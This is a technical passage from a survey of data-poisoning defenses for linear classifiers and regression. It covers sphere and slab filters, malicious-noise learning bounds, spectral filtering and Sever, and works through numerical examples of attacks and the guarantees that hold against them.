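At ε = 0.3, the attack on MNIST-1-7 puts almost all the poison at one location. This shifts the mean of one class sideways, which rotates the line between the two means and the slab filter with it. The poisoned points can then lie far beyond the mean of the other class. The sphere filter is too loose to stop them by itself.

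In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the clean class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the slab threshold is s = 8. The table shows how far left an attacker can place the poison when the defender computes the means, assuming the classes are equally large and all the poison is at one location with the label +1.

| Filter | Lowest first coordinate, r = 3 | Lowest first coordinate, r = 10 |
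|---|---|---|
| Fixed means | 0 | 0 |
| Computed means, ε = 0.05 | −0.45 | −2.95 |
| Computed means, ε = 0.3 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

With r = 10 and ε = 0.05, the attacker's best location for the poison is (−2.95, 9.82). Poison at that point moves the +1 mean only from (2, 0) to (1.55, 0.89), which tilts the line between the means by about 14 degrees. That tilt is enough to bring the poison inside the slab because the poison lies so far to the side. In high dimensions a sphere filter needs a large radius, so the attacker can place poison far to the side.

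With r = 3 and ε = 0.3, the attacker can widen the slab without rotating it. Poison at (−2.8, 0) pulls the +1 mean to (0.2, 0), so the means are 2.2 apart instead of 4. The filter multiplies a point's distance from its class mean by the distance between the means and compares the result with a fixed threshold s. Moving the means closer together therefore widens the slab from 2 to 3.6 on each side. The poison is 3 from the shifted mean, so it passes, even though it lies beyond the mean of the −1 class.

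### Sacrificed points and movable thresholds

Ũ covers only attacks in which every poisoned point survives. This restriction loses no generality when the filter is fixed, because a deleted point has no effect. But when the filter depends on the data, a deleted point still affects the class mean the filter uses, so an attacker can let some points be deleted so that others survive.

In the first section's one-feature example, a fixed sphere filter of radius 5 protects the model for any ε below 0.25. Suppose the defender instead computes the class means from the poisoned data, and the attacker adds 50 points at −21 and one at −8,266, all labelled +1. The mean of the +1 class moves to −16. The filter deletes the point at −8,266 and all 500 clean points of the class, but keeps the 50 points at −21, which lie exactly 5 from the mean. The trained model then misclassifies every clean point, at ε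 = 0.051. Even if the filter had kept all the clean points, as step (iii) assumes, the 50 points would have outweighed them, 1,050 to 1,000 per unit of θ. If all 51 poisoned points had to survive, they could lie no further out than −4.5, where they would do no harm.

Kloft and Laskov's detector avoids this weakness because rejected points never enter its mean. Limits on the inputs also help. An MNIST image has a Euclidean norm of at most 28, so adding one to a class of more than 6,000 images moves the class mean by less than 0.005.

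The attacker can also move the filter's thresholds when they depend on the training data. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed and warn that learning it from the data would expose the detector to attacks on the radius as well. The bound Ũ also holds the thresholds r and s fixed, but the defender that Koh and colleagues describe deletes a chosen share of each class, such as 5%, so the poison can change r and s.

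Suppose 1,000 clean points fall into two equal classes and the attacker adds 30 points to one of them, all close to −2,000. The filter deletes the 26 most extreme of the 530 points in that class, and all 26 are poisoned. The other four remain, and even one point that far away would reverse the model. A defender can prevent this attack by deleting a larger share of each class than the attacker could add, but that removes more clean data and doesn't stop the attacker from moving the mean.

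### Two points against a fixed filter

Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct poisoned points are enough if the filter is fixed and its feasible set is convex for each class.

For the hinge loss, the reason is similar to the four-point argument. At the trained θ, the gradients of the points' losses balance. A point with positive loss has gradient −yx, and a point with zero loss has gradient zero. The attacker can replace all the positive-loss points of one class with the same number of copies of their average. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and the defender's model still minimizes the training loss because the total gradient is unchanged. The attacker can leave out points with zero loss. In logistic regression, every point's gradient is −yx times a positive factor that depends on its score, so the average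 has to be weighted by that factor.

When the attacker can move the filter, a poisoned point that does not directly affect θ may still help the attacker by shifting the class mean. This is why the bound for data-dependent filters needs up to four locations instead of two.

The theorem makes attacks much cheaper to compute, since the attacker has to optimize two locations instead of hundreds. It also means that a poisoned set can consist of two tight clusters, and some filters are especially bad at catching clusters. Koh and colleagues tested three filters besides the sphere and slab:

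- The nearest-neighbor filter deletes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.
- The singular-vector filter finds the few directions that account for most of the data's squared length, and deletes points that stick out of the space these directions span.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, poison included, and deletes the points that this model fits worst.

With fixed parameters, the singular-vector and loss filters have convex feasible sets, so the theorem covers them. The nearest-neighbor filter's feasible set is not convex because it consists of separate regions around groups of points. In practice the defender fits all three filters to the poisoned data, and then none of them alone limits how far away the poison can be.

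Six identical points each have five neighbors at distance zero, so they pass the nearest-neighbor filter wherever they are. The singular-vector filter fails because the attacker can change its main direction. Suppose 1,000 clean points have length 10 and the attacker adds 30 identical points of length 1,000. The clean points have a total squared length of 100,000 and the poisoned ones 30 million, so the filter's main direction points almost exactly at the poisoned points. Because they lie so close to that direction, the filter deletes clean points instead.

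A single poisoned point can make the loss filter fail. In the first section's example, one point at −2,000 reverses the model. The reversed model fits that point perfectly and every clean point badly, so the filter deletes only clean points.

These filters therefore allow no useful certificate unless something else limits the inputs, such as a range for each feature or a fixed sphere filter. Even then, the 2017 method does not carry over directly. The 7×7 matrix works because a class mean is a simple weighted average, whereas neighbor distances, singular vectors and trained models depend on the poisoned points in more complicated ways. Among data-dependent filters, Steinhardt and colleagues compute bounds only for the sphere and the slab. Robust statistics has filters based on singular vectors with proofs, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the clean distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues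 note that research of this kind is meant to achieve good asymptotic performance, not numerical guarantees for a particular dataset.

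## Bounds that assume the shape of the clean distribution

The singular-vector filter that Koh and colleagues tested fails because the poisoned data determine both the directions it examines and the distance it allows. A defender who knows what family of distributions the clean inputs come from can use that knowledge to set the allowed distance instead. Some learning theorists do this for linear classifiers, which they call halfspaces because each one labels half of the space +1.

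The simplest family contains only the uniform distribution on the unit sphere, where every input has length 1 and all directions are equally likely. A broader family is the log-concave distributions, whose density has the form exp(−ψ(x)) for a convex function ψ. They include the normal, exponential and logistic distributions and the uniform distribution over any convex set. A log-concave density has a single peak and thin tails. Most theorems also require the distribution to be isotropic, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Under these assumptions, the probability that a clean point lies more than β standard deviations from the mean in a given direction is at most e^(1−β), or about 6 in a billion for β = 20.

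### Malicious noise

Valiant proposed the standard attack model, malicious noise, in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives a clean one with probability 1 − α, labelled correctly by an unknown linear classifier. With probability α, the attacker supplies any input with any label. The noise rate α is therefore the expected poisoned share of the training set. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error on fresh clean data is at most a target τ. (Most of the literature writes η for the noise rate and ε for the target error.)

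This attacker knows the clean distribution, the learner's current state and all earlier examples, but not the clean examples still to come. In the game of Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker sees the whole clean set first and then adds exactly εn points. Malicious noise replaces clean points instead of adding to them, but the replaced points are chosen at random, so the rest are still a random sample. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, note that their results also hold against a stronger attacker who may alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any way.

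The theory also assumes that some linear classifier labels every clean point correctly, an assumption the 2017 certificate does not need.

### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below τ if the noise rate is τ/(1 + τ) or higher, however much data and computing time it has. Their proof draws positive and negative examples from separate sources. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short version that uses a single source.

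Suppose classifiers A and B, one of which is correct, disagree about an input u and agree about an input v. A clean input is u with probability τ and v otherwise. The attacker always submits u with the incorrect classifier's label. The learner sees u with the right label with probability (1 − α)τ and with the wrong label with probability α. When α = τ/(1 + τ), these probabilities are equal, and the data look the same whichever classifier is correct. Any model the learner chooses therefore has an error of at least τ either when A is correct or when B is correct. An attacker with a larger share can achieve the same result by submitting clean points some of the time.

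For a target error of 10%, the limit is α = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 examples, on average 900 are at v, 100 are at u with the right label, and 100 are at u with the wrong label. That is one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, so ε = 0.1. In general α = ε/(1 + ε), so by this limit no learner can guarantee an error below the poisoning rate ε.

A model that is allowed to answer at random does somewhat better, because tossing a coin at u halves its error there. The same argument gives a limit of 2τ/(1 + 2τ), the form given in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

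With enough data, a learner that minimizes training mistakes could come close to the limit, since poison raises its clean training error by at most ε. The data requirement grows near the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a noise rate of τ/(1 + τ) − Δ needs on the order of τ/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the number of features for linear classifiers through the origin. With 784 features and τ = 0.1, that is about 79,000 examples for Δ = 0.01 and 880,000 for Δ = 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

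Computing time is the harder obstacle, since minimizing the number of mistakes on noisy data is NP-hard. Efficient learners that make no assumption about the inputs tolerate far less poison. One approach is to train on many small random subsets, so that at least one is likely to contain no poison, and then pick the model that does best on fresh data. If the learner needs s examples and the poisoned share α is log(s)/s, a subset is clean with probability about 1/s, so about s attempts are enough. For s = 10,000, the tolerated share is 0.09%. Since s grows with the number of features, the tolerated share shrinks roughly as τ/d.

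### Deleting points along suspicious directions

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, used the shape of the clean distribution to detect poison. If clean inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the average of ⟨w, x⟩² is 1/d for every direction w of length 1. If the average over the training data is much higher in some direction, the data must contain poison.

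1. Draw m examples, where m is a polynomial in d/τ, and ignore any input that is not on the sphere.
2. Find the direction w in which the average of ⟨w, x⟩² is highest.
3. If that average is at least 10 log(m)/d, delete every example whose own ⟨w, x⟩² is at least 10 log(m)/d, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, average the vectors yx over the remaining examples and use the result as θ.

This filter deletes points that lie far along the main directions of the data, whereas Koh and colleagues' singular-vector filter deletes points that lie far from those directions. The attacker can influence which direction the algorithm examines but cannot change the cut-off, which depends only on m and d.

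The proof shows that each round of deletion removes far more poisoned points than clean ones. Take d = 10,000 and m = d³, a trillion examples, roughly the order of magnitude the proof needs. The cut-off is then 0.0276, compared with a clean average of 0.0001. When a round begins, the average of ⟨w, x⟩² is at least 0.0276. Clean points contribute at most 0.0002 of this. Poisoned points below the cut-off contribute at most 0.0138, because they make up at most half of the sample. Poisoned points above the cut-off supply the rest. Since ⟨w, x⟩² is at most 1 for each of them, they make up at least 1.3% of the sample, or 13 billion points. The round deletes all of these and at most about 1.7 million clean points. There are fewer than 40 rounds, so the total loss of clean data is negligible.

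The remaining poison is scattered, which limits its effect on the average in step 4. The clean points contribute a vector in the right direction with length of order 1/√d. Without the filter, identical poisoned points could contribute a vector of length α, so α would have to be well below 1/√d. After filtering, no direction has an average square above 10 log(m)/d, so the poison contributes a vector of length at most √(10α log(m)/d). Both contributions now shrink as 1/√d, so the dimension cancels except in the logarithm, and the error is of order √(α log m). For a target error τ, the algorithm therefore tolerates a noise rate of order τ²/log(d/τ).

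For isotropic log-concave inputs, averaging is not accurate even on clean data. Klivans and colleagues therefore use the filter and the average to produce weak classifiers and combine many of them by boosting. Boosting trains each new classifier on a reweighted sample. The reweighting can multiply the noise rate by up to 1/τ, and the tolerated rate falls to order τ³/log²(d/τ).

### Looking only near the boundary

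Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, raised the tolerated rate under isotropic log-concave inputs to Cτ, where C is a constant independent of the dimension d. Their learner minimizes the hinge loss in stages. Minimizing it once over all the data tolerates a rate of only about τ²/√d, because the attacker can put all the poison directly opposite the correct weights.

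Each stage starts from the current model and reduces its error by a constant factor. If the factor is 2, about seven stages bring the error below 1%. The learner does three things in each stage.

1. It keeps only the points in a band around the current boundary. The width of the band is proportional to the current error.
2. It gives each point in the band a weight between 0 and 1.
3. It minimizes the weighted hinge loss over models close to the current one, with the loss rescaled to the width of the band.

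Far from the boundary, all models close to the current one agree with the correct classifier on almost every clean point. Inside the band, the new model needs only a moderately low error rate, because the band contains a small share of the clean data. But the band shrinks at each stage, and the attacker can put all the poison inside it. With α = 0.001 and a band that contains 1% of the clean points, poison makes up about 9% of the points there. The last band contains a share of the clean data proportional to τ, so α has to be below Cτ for the poison to remain a small minority.

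The learner reweights points instead of deleting them. The weights must add up to nearly as much as if every point had weight 1, and the weighted average of ⟨w, x⟩² must stay below a limit for every model w close to the current one. Weights of 1 for clean points and 0 for poisoned ones meet both conditions. The learner doesn't know which points are clean, but the proof shows that any weights that meet both conditions are good enough, and the learner can find such weights in polynomial time.

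The band makes the second condition strict. Clean points in a band of half-width 0.01 have scores of about 0.01 under the current model and models close to it, whereas their standard deviation in an ordinary direction is 1. A poisoned point far out along the direction of one of these models could have a very large hinge loss, so it has to receive a low weight.

The table compares the rates that efficient learners tolerate. The last column sets every hidden constant to 1, with τ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, to show how the formulas behave.

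| Method | Clean inputs | Tolerated share, up to a constant | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random subsets | Any | τ/d, ignoring logarithms | 0.001% |
| Averaging without a filter | Uniform on the sphere | τ/√d | 0.1% |
| Averaging after removing pairs of points that are too close together | Uniform on the sphere | τ/(d log(d/τ))^(1/4) | 0.54% |
| Klivans and colleagues | Uniform on the sphere | τ²/log(d/τ) | 0.087% |
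| Klivans and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | τ³/log²(d/τ) | 0.00075% |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | τ | 10% |
| Kearns and Li's limit for any learner | Any | τ/(1 + τ), exact | 9.1% |

The value for Awasthi and colleagues exceeds the limit, so the true C must be below 1. The table also shows that the order of growth is a poor guide to a particular problem. With equal constants and τ = 0.1, the filter of Klivans and colleagues tolerates more poison than removing close pairs only when there are more than about 90 million features.

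Later papers kept this noise rate while reducing the number of examples or the computation needed. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) proves that the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs about d/τ examples and runs in time proportional to the size of the data, apart from logarithmic factors. It also works in bands and gradually reduces the weight of corrupted points.

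*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) extends the filter from directions to low-degree polynomials. The extended filter deletes points until every such polynomial that is small on average under the assumed distribution is also small on average over the remaining data.

### Noise rates that do not shrink with the target error

The limit of Kearns and Li applies even when inputs are uniform on the sphere. Two boundaries at a small angle classify a thin wedge of inputs differently, and the attacker can fill that wedge with wrongly labelled points. This attack fails if there are no clean points near the boundary.

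A margin is a gap of width γ between the clean points and the boundary. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) proves that when a margin is the only assumption, no learner that minimizes a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, can tolerate a poisoning rate above the order of τγ. The paper's algorithm, which does not minimize a convex loss, tolerates a rate higher by a factor of √log(1/γ).

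*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) assumes a margin and also assumes that the clean inputs come from at most 64 equally likely log-concave clusters, each with a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in every direction. The learner finds weights that limit the spread of the data, then minimizes the weighted hinge loss. The weighting step follows the method of Awasthi and colleagues, but it is done only once and without a band. The learner is close to the one that Steinhardt and colleagues study, with a soft filter instead of a hard one.

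The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the final model, which minimizes the loss. If the model misclassified a clean point, many clean points from the same cluster would have nearly the same score and would pull the model in the same direction. Poisoned points would have to balance that pull, but the weights prevent this. The tolerated rate therefore depends on the size of the clusters and not on τ.

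The theorem is one of the few in this line of work with explicit constants, but they are far from practical. It requires a noise rate of at most 2⁻³², or about one poisoned point in 4.3 billion. The margin must be at least 16 log(2/τ)/√d, which for τ = 0.01 is about 85 standard deviations of a cluster. With 10,000 features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a sample size of about 170 trillion, of which about 39,000 examples may be poisoned. Shen made little effort to optimize the constants, but expects that this method cannot get close to the maximum possible rate of 1/2.

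*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) considers classifiers that use only s of the d features, again assuming a margin and concentrated inputs. The learner needs on the order of s² log⁵ d examples, so adding irrelevant features requires little extra data. These methods use polynomial inequalities to bound how far the data spread, and *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) proves that they sometimes need inequalities of higher degree, which take more computation.

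### How these guarantees compare with the 2017 certificate

The certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the error on MNIST-1-7 to 7% at ε = 0.3, although Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee less than 30% at that rate. The results are compatible because the certificate applies to one clean dataset and an oracle filter, which could reveal whether A or B is correct in the two-classifier argument.

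The theorems on malicious noise need no oracle or clean data. If their assumptions hold, they apply to a model trained on live, poisoned data, which the 2017 certificate does not cover, and they bound its test error directly, without the approximations in steps (i) and (iii).

However, the theorems seldom provide a usable number. If a defender expects 5% of the data to be poisoned, the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues limits the error to about 0.05/C, provided that this limit is below a second constant. The paper gives no value for either constant. The limit would be 10% if C were 0.5, but 100% if C were 0.05. The theorems also apply to purpose-built learners, while Steinhardt and colleagues certify an ordinary support vector machine.

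### When the assumed family is wrong

Real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose a word occurs in one of every 10,000 e-mails in a spam dataset. After rescaling to variance 1, that feature lies about 100 standard deviations from its mean in every e-mail that contains the word, which would be practically impossible under an isotropic log-concave distribution. An attacker could add many messages with the word until the spread in that direction looks suspicious. The filter of Klivans and colleagues would then delete the legitimate e-mails that contain the word along with the attacker's, if its cut-off is below 100.

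Data with well-separated classes cause a different problem for the banded algorithm. Under a log-concave distribution, the share of clean points in the band around the boundary is always proportional to the band's width. If the classes are two distant clusters, the band may be almost empty. With a poisoned share of 1% and only 0.1% of the clean points in the band, poison can make up about 91% of the points in it and largely determine the next model. The proof then no longer limits the error, whereas the 2017 certificate gives its best results on well-separated data.

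The isotropic condition is also hard to meet. To rescale the data to mean 0 and variance 1, a defender must estimate the mean and variance from the poisoned sample, which gives the attacker another way to influence the filter. Some filters in robust statistics avoid this problem by assuming only that the clean data have bounded variance.

The labels can violate the assumptions too. If no linear classifier improves on the 12% test error of the clean IMDB model, the misclassified reviews count as noise in the theory. At a noise rate of 12%, the limit of Kearns and Li rules out any guarantee of error below 13.6%, before an attacker adds anything.

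A learner usually gets no warning when an assumption fails. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of noise-tolerant learners. In testable learning, the algorithm first checks whether the data satisfy the assumptions and gives a guarantee only if they do. The paper does this for Massart noise, in which each label flips with some probability below one half and the inputs don't change. A poisoning attacker also changes the inputs, so a failed check could mean either that the assumption is wrong or that the attacker tampered with the data.

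## Filtering by spread, gradients or loss

A defender can fit a filter to poisoned data and still prove a bound on the damage if the filter limits the spread of the remaining points in every direction. The defender needs to know an upper limit on the variance of the clean points, but not their true mean or the family of distributions they come from.

### How spread limits a shift of the mean

Pick any direction and look only at where the surviving points lie along it. Let α be the poisoned share of these points, m_c the mean position of the clean ones and m_p that of the poisoned ones. Suppose that the variance of all the points together is at most σ². The variance of two groups combined is the weighted average of their separate variances plus α(1 − α)(m_p − m_c)², so

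α(1 − α)(m_p − m_c)² ≤ σ²

|m_p − m_c| ≤ σ/√(α(1 − α))

shift of the mean = α|m_p − m_c| ≤ σ√(α/(1 − α)).

The bound holds wherever the attacker puts the points, and the number of features does not appear in it. With 3% poison, the mean moves by at most 0.18σ in any direction.

A sphere filter allows a much larger shift, because its radius has to grow with the number of features. If each of 784 features has variance σ², a typical clean point is about σ√784 = 28σ from the mean. An attacker who puts 3% of the points at that distance in one direction moves the mean by 0.03 × 28σ = 0.84σ, even if the poison cannot move the filter's center. But this also raises the variance in that direction to about 24σ², which a filter that checks spread would detect.

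Replacing the mean with a median does not solve the problem. Suppose every feature is normally distributed and the attacker sets all the features of the poisoned points to a very high value. With 3% poison, the median of each feature moves by only 0.039σ, but over 784 features these shifts add up to a distance of 1.1σ. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to all the points, has the same weakness. Tukey's median avoids it by considering every direction at once, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

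### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and four co-authors introduced an efficient filter based on this idea in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gave a more practical version. The filter builds on a method that Klivans and colleagues used against malicious noise, but the error of that earlier method still grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomized form of the filter, which works as follows.

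1. Find the direction in which the current points have the largest variance.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a cut-off somewhat above σ², stop and return the mean of the points.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the current mean along that direction.
4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every point that reaches it, and return to step 1.

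Suppose a dataset has 9,700 clean points, with 784 features of variance 1, and 300 poisoned points, all at one location, 28 from the clean mean. The top direction points almost exactly at the poison. Each poisoned point has a score of about 738, and an average clean point has a score of 1.7, so the poisoned points account for 93% of the total score. Every threshold the filter can draw deletes all the poisoned points, and most delete no clean points. The average number of clean points deleted is about 22.

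The filter deletes each point with probability proportional to its score, so on average it deletes more poison than clean data whenever poison accounts for more than half of the total score. The total score is the number of points times the variance in the top direction. Clean points can contribute only about σ² per point, plus the square of the shift in the mean. If the variance is well above that, poison must account for most of the excess.

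When the variance is only slightly too high, clean points account for most of the total score because there are so many of them. The filter then sets every score to zero except those of the most extreme points, keeping as many as the attacker could have added. Few clean points lie that far out, and Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the poison accounts for at least half of the remaining score.

A single round can still remove many clean points if the random threshold is low. The proof therefore tracks the number of poisoned points remaining plus the number of clean points missing. The expected value of this sum never rises from one round to the next, so the sum is unlikely to grow to several times its starting value. With probability at least 2/3, the share of clean points missing never exceeds 6α, even if the attacker can replace clean points as well as add new ones. With 3% poison, that limit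 is 18%.

### Resilience

Missing clean points also move the mean. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, defined a property that limits this effect. A set of points is resilient around a center μ, for a share β and a distance b, if deleting any choice of points up to a share β of the set leaves the mean within b of μ.

Bounded variance implies resilience, by the same three-line proof as before, with the deleted clean points as one group and the remaining ones as the other. If the clean variance is at most σ², deleting a share β of the clean points moves their mean by at most σ√(β/(1 − β)), which is again about 0.18σ for β = 0.03.

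Resilience is enough, in principle, to recover the mean of the clean data. The defender finds any resilient subset that contains a fraction 1 − α of the points and returns its mean. With 3% poison, the chosen subset and the clean set each contain 97% of the data, so they share at least 94% of it, which is at least 96.9% of either set. By resilience, the mean of the shared points is within b of each set's center, so the two centers are at most 2b apart. If the variance is at most σ², the error is at most 0.36σ in any number of dimensions.

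Searching every possible subset is impractical. With 1,000 points, 30 of them poisoned, there are about 10⁵⁷ subsets of the right size. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant therefore connect resilience to variance, which an algorithm can check quickly. They prove that if a set is resilient to the deletion of half its points for a distance b, then half of its points have a variance of at most 288b² in every direction. This bound has a large constant, as it allows a standard deviation of about 17b.

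They also consider the case where clean points are a minority. An attacker who controls half the points can submit a shifted copy of the clean data, and nobody can tell which set is genuine. A defender who picks one at random is right half the time. More generally, if the clean share is κ, a randomized procedure can get close to the clean mean with probability at least κ/2.

If a defender knows only a limit on the variance, no filter can reduce the error much below σ√α. Suppose 97% of the points lie at −0.18σ and the other 3% at 5.69σ, so the whole set has mean 0 and variance σ². The true mean is 0 if every point is clean and −0.18σ if the outlying 3% are poison. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.09σ in one of them.

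A defender who knows more about the clean data can prove a tighter bound. If the variance of the clean points is exactly 1 in every direction and the filter accepts at most 1.1, the clean points account for most of the allowed variance. With 3% poison and no clean deletions, the three-line argument then gives a shift of at most 0.063 instead of 0.18. In general the filter also deletes clean points from the tails, which lowers the clean variance and lets the poison contribute more, so the proofs have to bound how much of the clean variance comes from the tails.

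According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the error is of order α√log(1/α) if the clean distribution has variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It is of order α^(1−1/k) if only the k-th moments are bounded. Ignoring constants, at α = 0.03 the first formula gives 0.056 and the second gives 0.072 for k = 4, compared with 0.17 for √α. If the attacker can replace points, a broad class of algorithms cannot improve on the first formula in polynomial time. The 2025 extension of filtering to low-degree polynomials also requires knowing more than the variance.

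### From means to models: Sever

A filter that protects the mean of the inputs is not enough to protect a classifier, because the harm a point does also depends on its label and the model. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead applies the spectral filter to the gradient of each training point's loss. Unconstrained training ends where the average gradient is zero, so poisoned points can affect the result only by shifting that average.

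Sever trains the model on all the data and computes each point's gradient at the trained parameters. It subtracts the average gradient from each, finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, and scores each point by the squared length of its vector along that direction. If the average score is above a cut-off, Sever deletes the points whose scores reach a random threshold and trains again. Otherwise it returns the model. The defender can use an existing training program unchanged, and the only extra computation is the top singular vector of a matrix with one row per point.

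Sever can catch the single point at −2,000 that defeats the loss filter in the first section's one-feature example. At the trained model, the gradients sum to zero. Each of the 1,000 clean points has a gradient of −1, so the poisoned point has a gradient of +1,000. Its score is a million, while each clean point's score is 1. The random threshold always removes the poisoned point and has only a one-in-a-million chance of also removing clean points. Retraining then gives θ = 1.

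The example depends on which slope the program records at a corner in the loss function. At the trained model, the poisoned point's hinge loss has just reached zero, and its slope there can be anything from 0 to 2,000. If the program recorded 0, the recorded gradients would no longer balance, so it would miss the poisoned point.

### The theorem for Sever

The theorem makes two assumptions about the clean points, and both must hold at every model the learner may choose. The variance of the clean gradients must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average must be within σ√α of the gradient of the test loss, which requires a large enough sample. The learner must also find an approximate critical point, a model from which no permitted move lowers the training loss at a rate above some small γ.

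With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a model from which no permitted move lowers the test loss at a rate above γ plus a constant times σ√α. The number of features does not appear in this bound, although σ may depend on it.

The theorem does not require a convex loss, so it also applies to neural networks that meet its conditions. But its guarantee is much weaker when the loss is not convex, because a bad local minimum also has a slope of zero. An attacker who steers training into one does not violate the guarantee, however many mistakes the model makes.

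If the loss is convex and all permitted models lie within a radius ρ, the test loss exceeds the best possible value by at most the order of (σ√α + γ)ρ. If the loss also has curvature of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is at most of order (ασ² + γ²)/ξ. For the hinge and logistic losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a separate bound on the excess of order α^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, under conditions on the inputs alone. The average of ⟨w, x⟩² must be at most 1 for every unit vector w, and not too many inputs may lie near any one hyperplane.

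### Sever on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear regression and support vector machines. For regression, they trained on 3,084 of 4,084 chemical compounds, each described by 410 features. Their poison canceled the relationship between features and response in the clean data, so the trained model predicted zero for every compound. They then adjusted the attack to get past simpler filters, which delete points based on loss, distance from the mean or gradient length.

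With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they deleted mainly clean points, which gave the poison more influence. When the researchers tuned the attack against Sever instead, its error stayed fairly small.

The spam experiments used the Enron data and attacks generated with the method of Koh and colleagues. The clean error was 3%. At ε = 0.01, the worst attack raised Sever's error to 7.3%, while the other defences had errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. At ε = 0.03, Sever's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% in the worst case.

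In the six worst attacks, some poisoned points were classified correctly at first, with zero loss and hence zero gradient. After Sever removed the other poison and trained again, the model began to misclassify these points, and their scores rose. But the experiment allowed only two rounds of deletion. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

The experiments use a different version of Sever from the one in the theorem. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and each time deletes a fixed share of the points, taking those with the highest scores, without a random threshold or a variance cut-off. The researchers set that share from the true poisoning rate, which a real defender would have to guess, and chose the regularization strength on clean data. They reran the six attacks unchanged against the third round, although an attacker who expected three rounds might have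 hidden the poison for longer.

### What the variance limit costs

The defender no longer needs an oracle for the class means, but has to supply σ. If σ is too low, even clean data do not meet the cut-off, so the filter keeps deleting them. If σ is too high, the attacker has proportionally more room to do damage. The defender cannot determine the right value from the poisoned data set and has to take it from trusted data or prior knowledge.

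One value of σ also has to cover every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that in practice the gradients often vary widely in a few directions and little in the rest. Suppose data with 784 features has a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The cut-off must be at least 5² = 25 to accept the clean data, so the filter allows a shift of up to 5 × 0.18 ≈ 0.88 in any direction, slightly more than the 0.84 that the sphere filter allowed.

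The constants hidden in the theorem for Sever are also large. Its proof uses a cut-off of 12σ² and requires at least two thirds of the data to remain, but allows the filter to delete up to 11 times as many points as the attacker supplied. These conditions are compatible only if α is at most 1/33, or about 3%. At 3%, these conditions and the variance argument together limit the average clean gradient at the final model to about 1.3σ, ignoring sampling and training error.

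Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss, the length limit ρ is 1, and yx is close to 1 along some direction for all the clean points. For some permitted model, about half of the clean points have a gradient near −1 in that direction and the others have a gradient of 0, so σ is at least 0.5. Permitted models lie up to 2 apart, so with σ = 0.5 the bound on the excess loss is 2 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 1.3, which is more than the total loss of 1 for the untrained model θ = 0. An analysis with better constants might give a useful number, but even without its constant, the α^(1/4) formula gives 0.42 at α = 0.03 and falls to 0.1 only when one point in 10,000 is poisoned.

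The theorems also require more data than most of the test datasets contain. The table gives the sample sizes calculated from the formulas with every constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Result | Formula | Dataset and poisoned share | Points required | Training points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, bounded variance | d/α | MNIST-1-7, 3% | 26,000 | 13,007 |
| Mean, variance 1 and normal-like tails | d/α² | MNIST-1-7, 3% | 871,000 | 13,007 |
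| Sever, hinge or logistic loss | d/α | Enron, 3% | 171,000 | 4,137 |
| Sever, linear regression | d⁵/α² | Drug data, 10% | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3,084 |

Sever nevertheless worked on two of these datasets. The formulas give sample sizes that are enough for the proof, and the filter may need far fewer samples. But a designer cannot use the theorem to certify the result on either dataset.

### Deleting the points that fit worst

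Trimming is a simpler approach that needs no limit on the variance. The defender looks for the model and the subset of points that fit each other best, and discards the rest. According to *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020), Rousseeuw introduced the squared-loss version for linear regression, called least trimmed squares, in 1984, and its main drawback is that computing it exactly takes a lot of computation.

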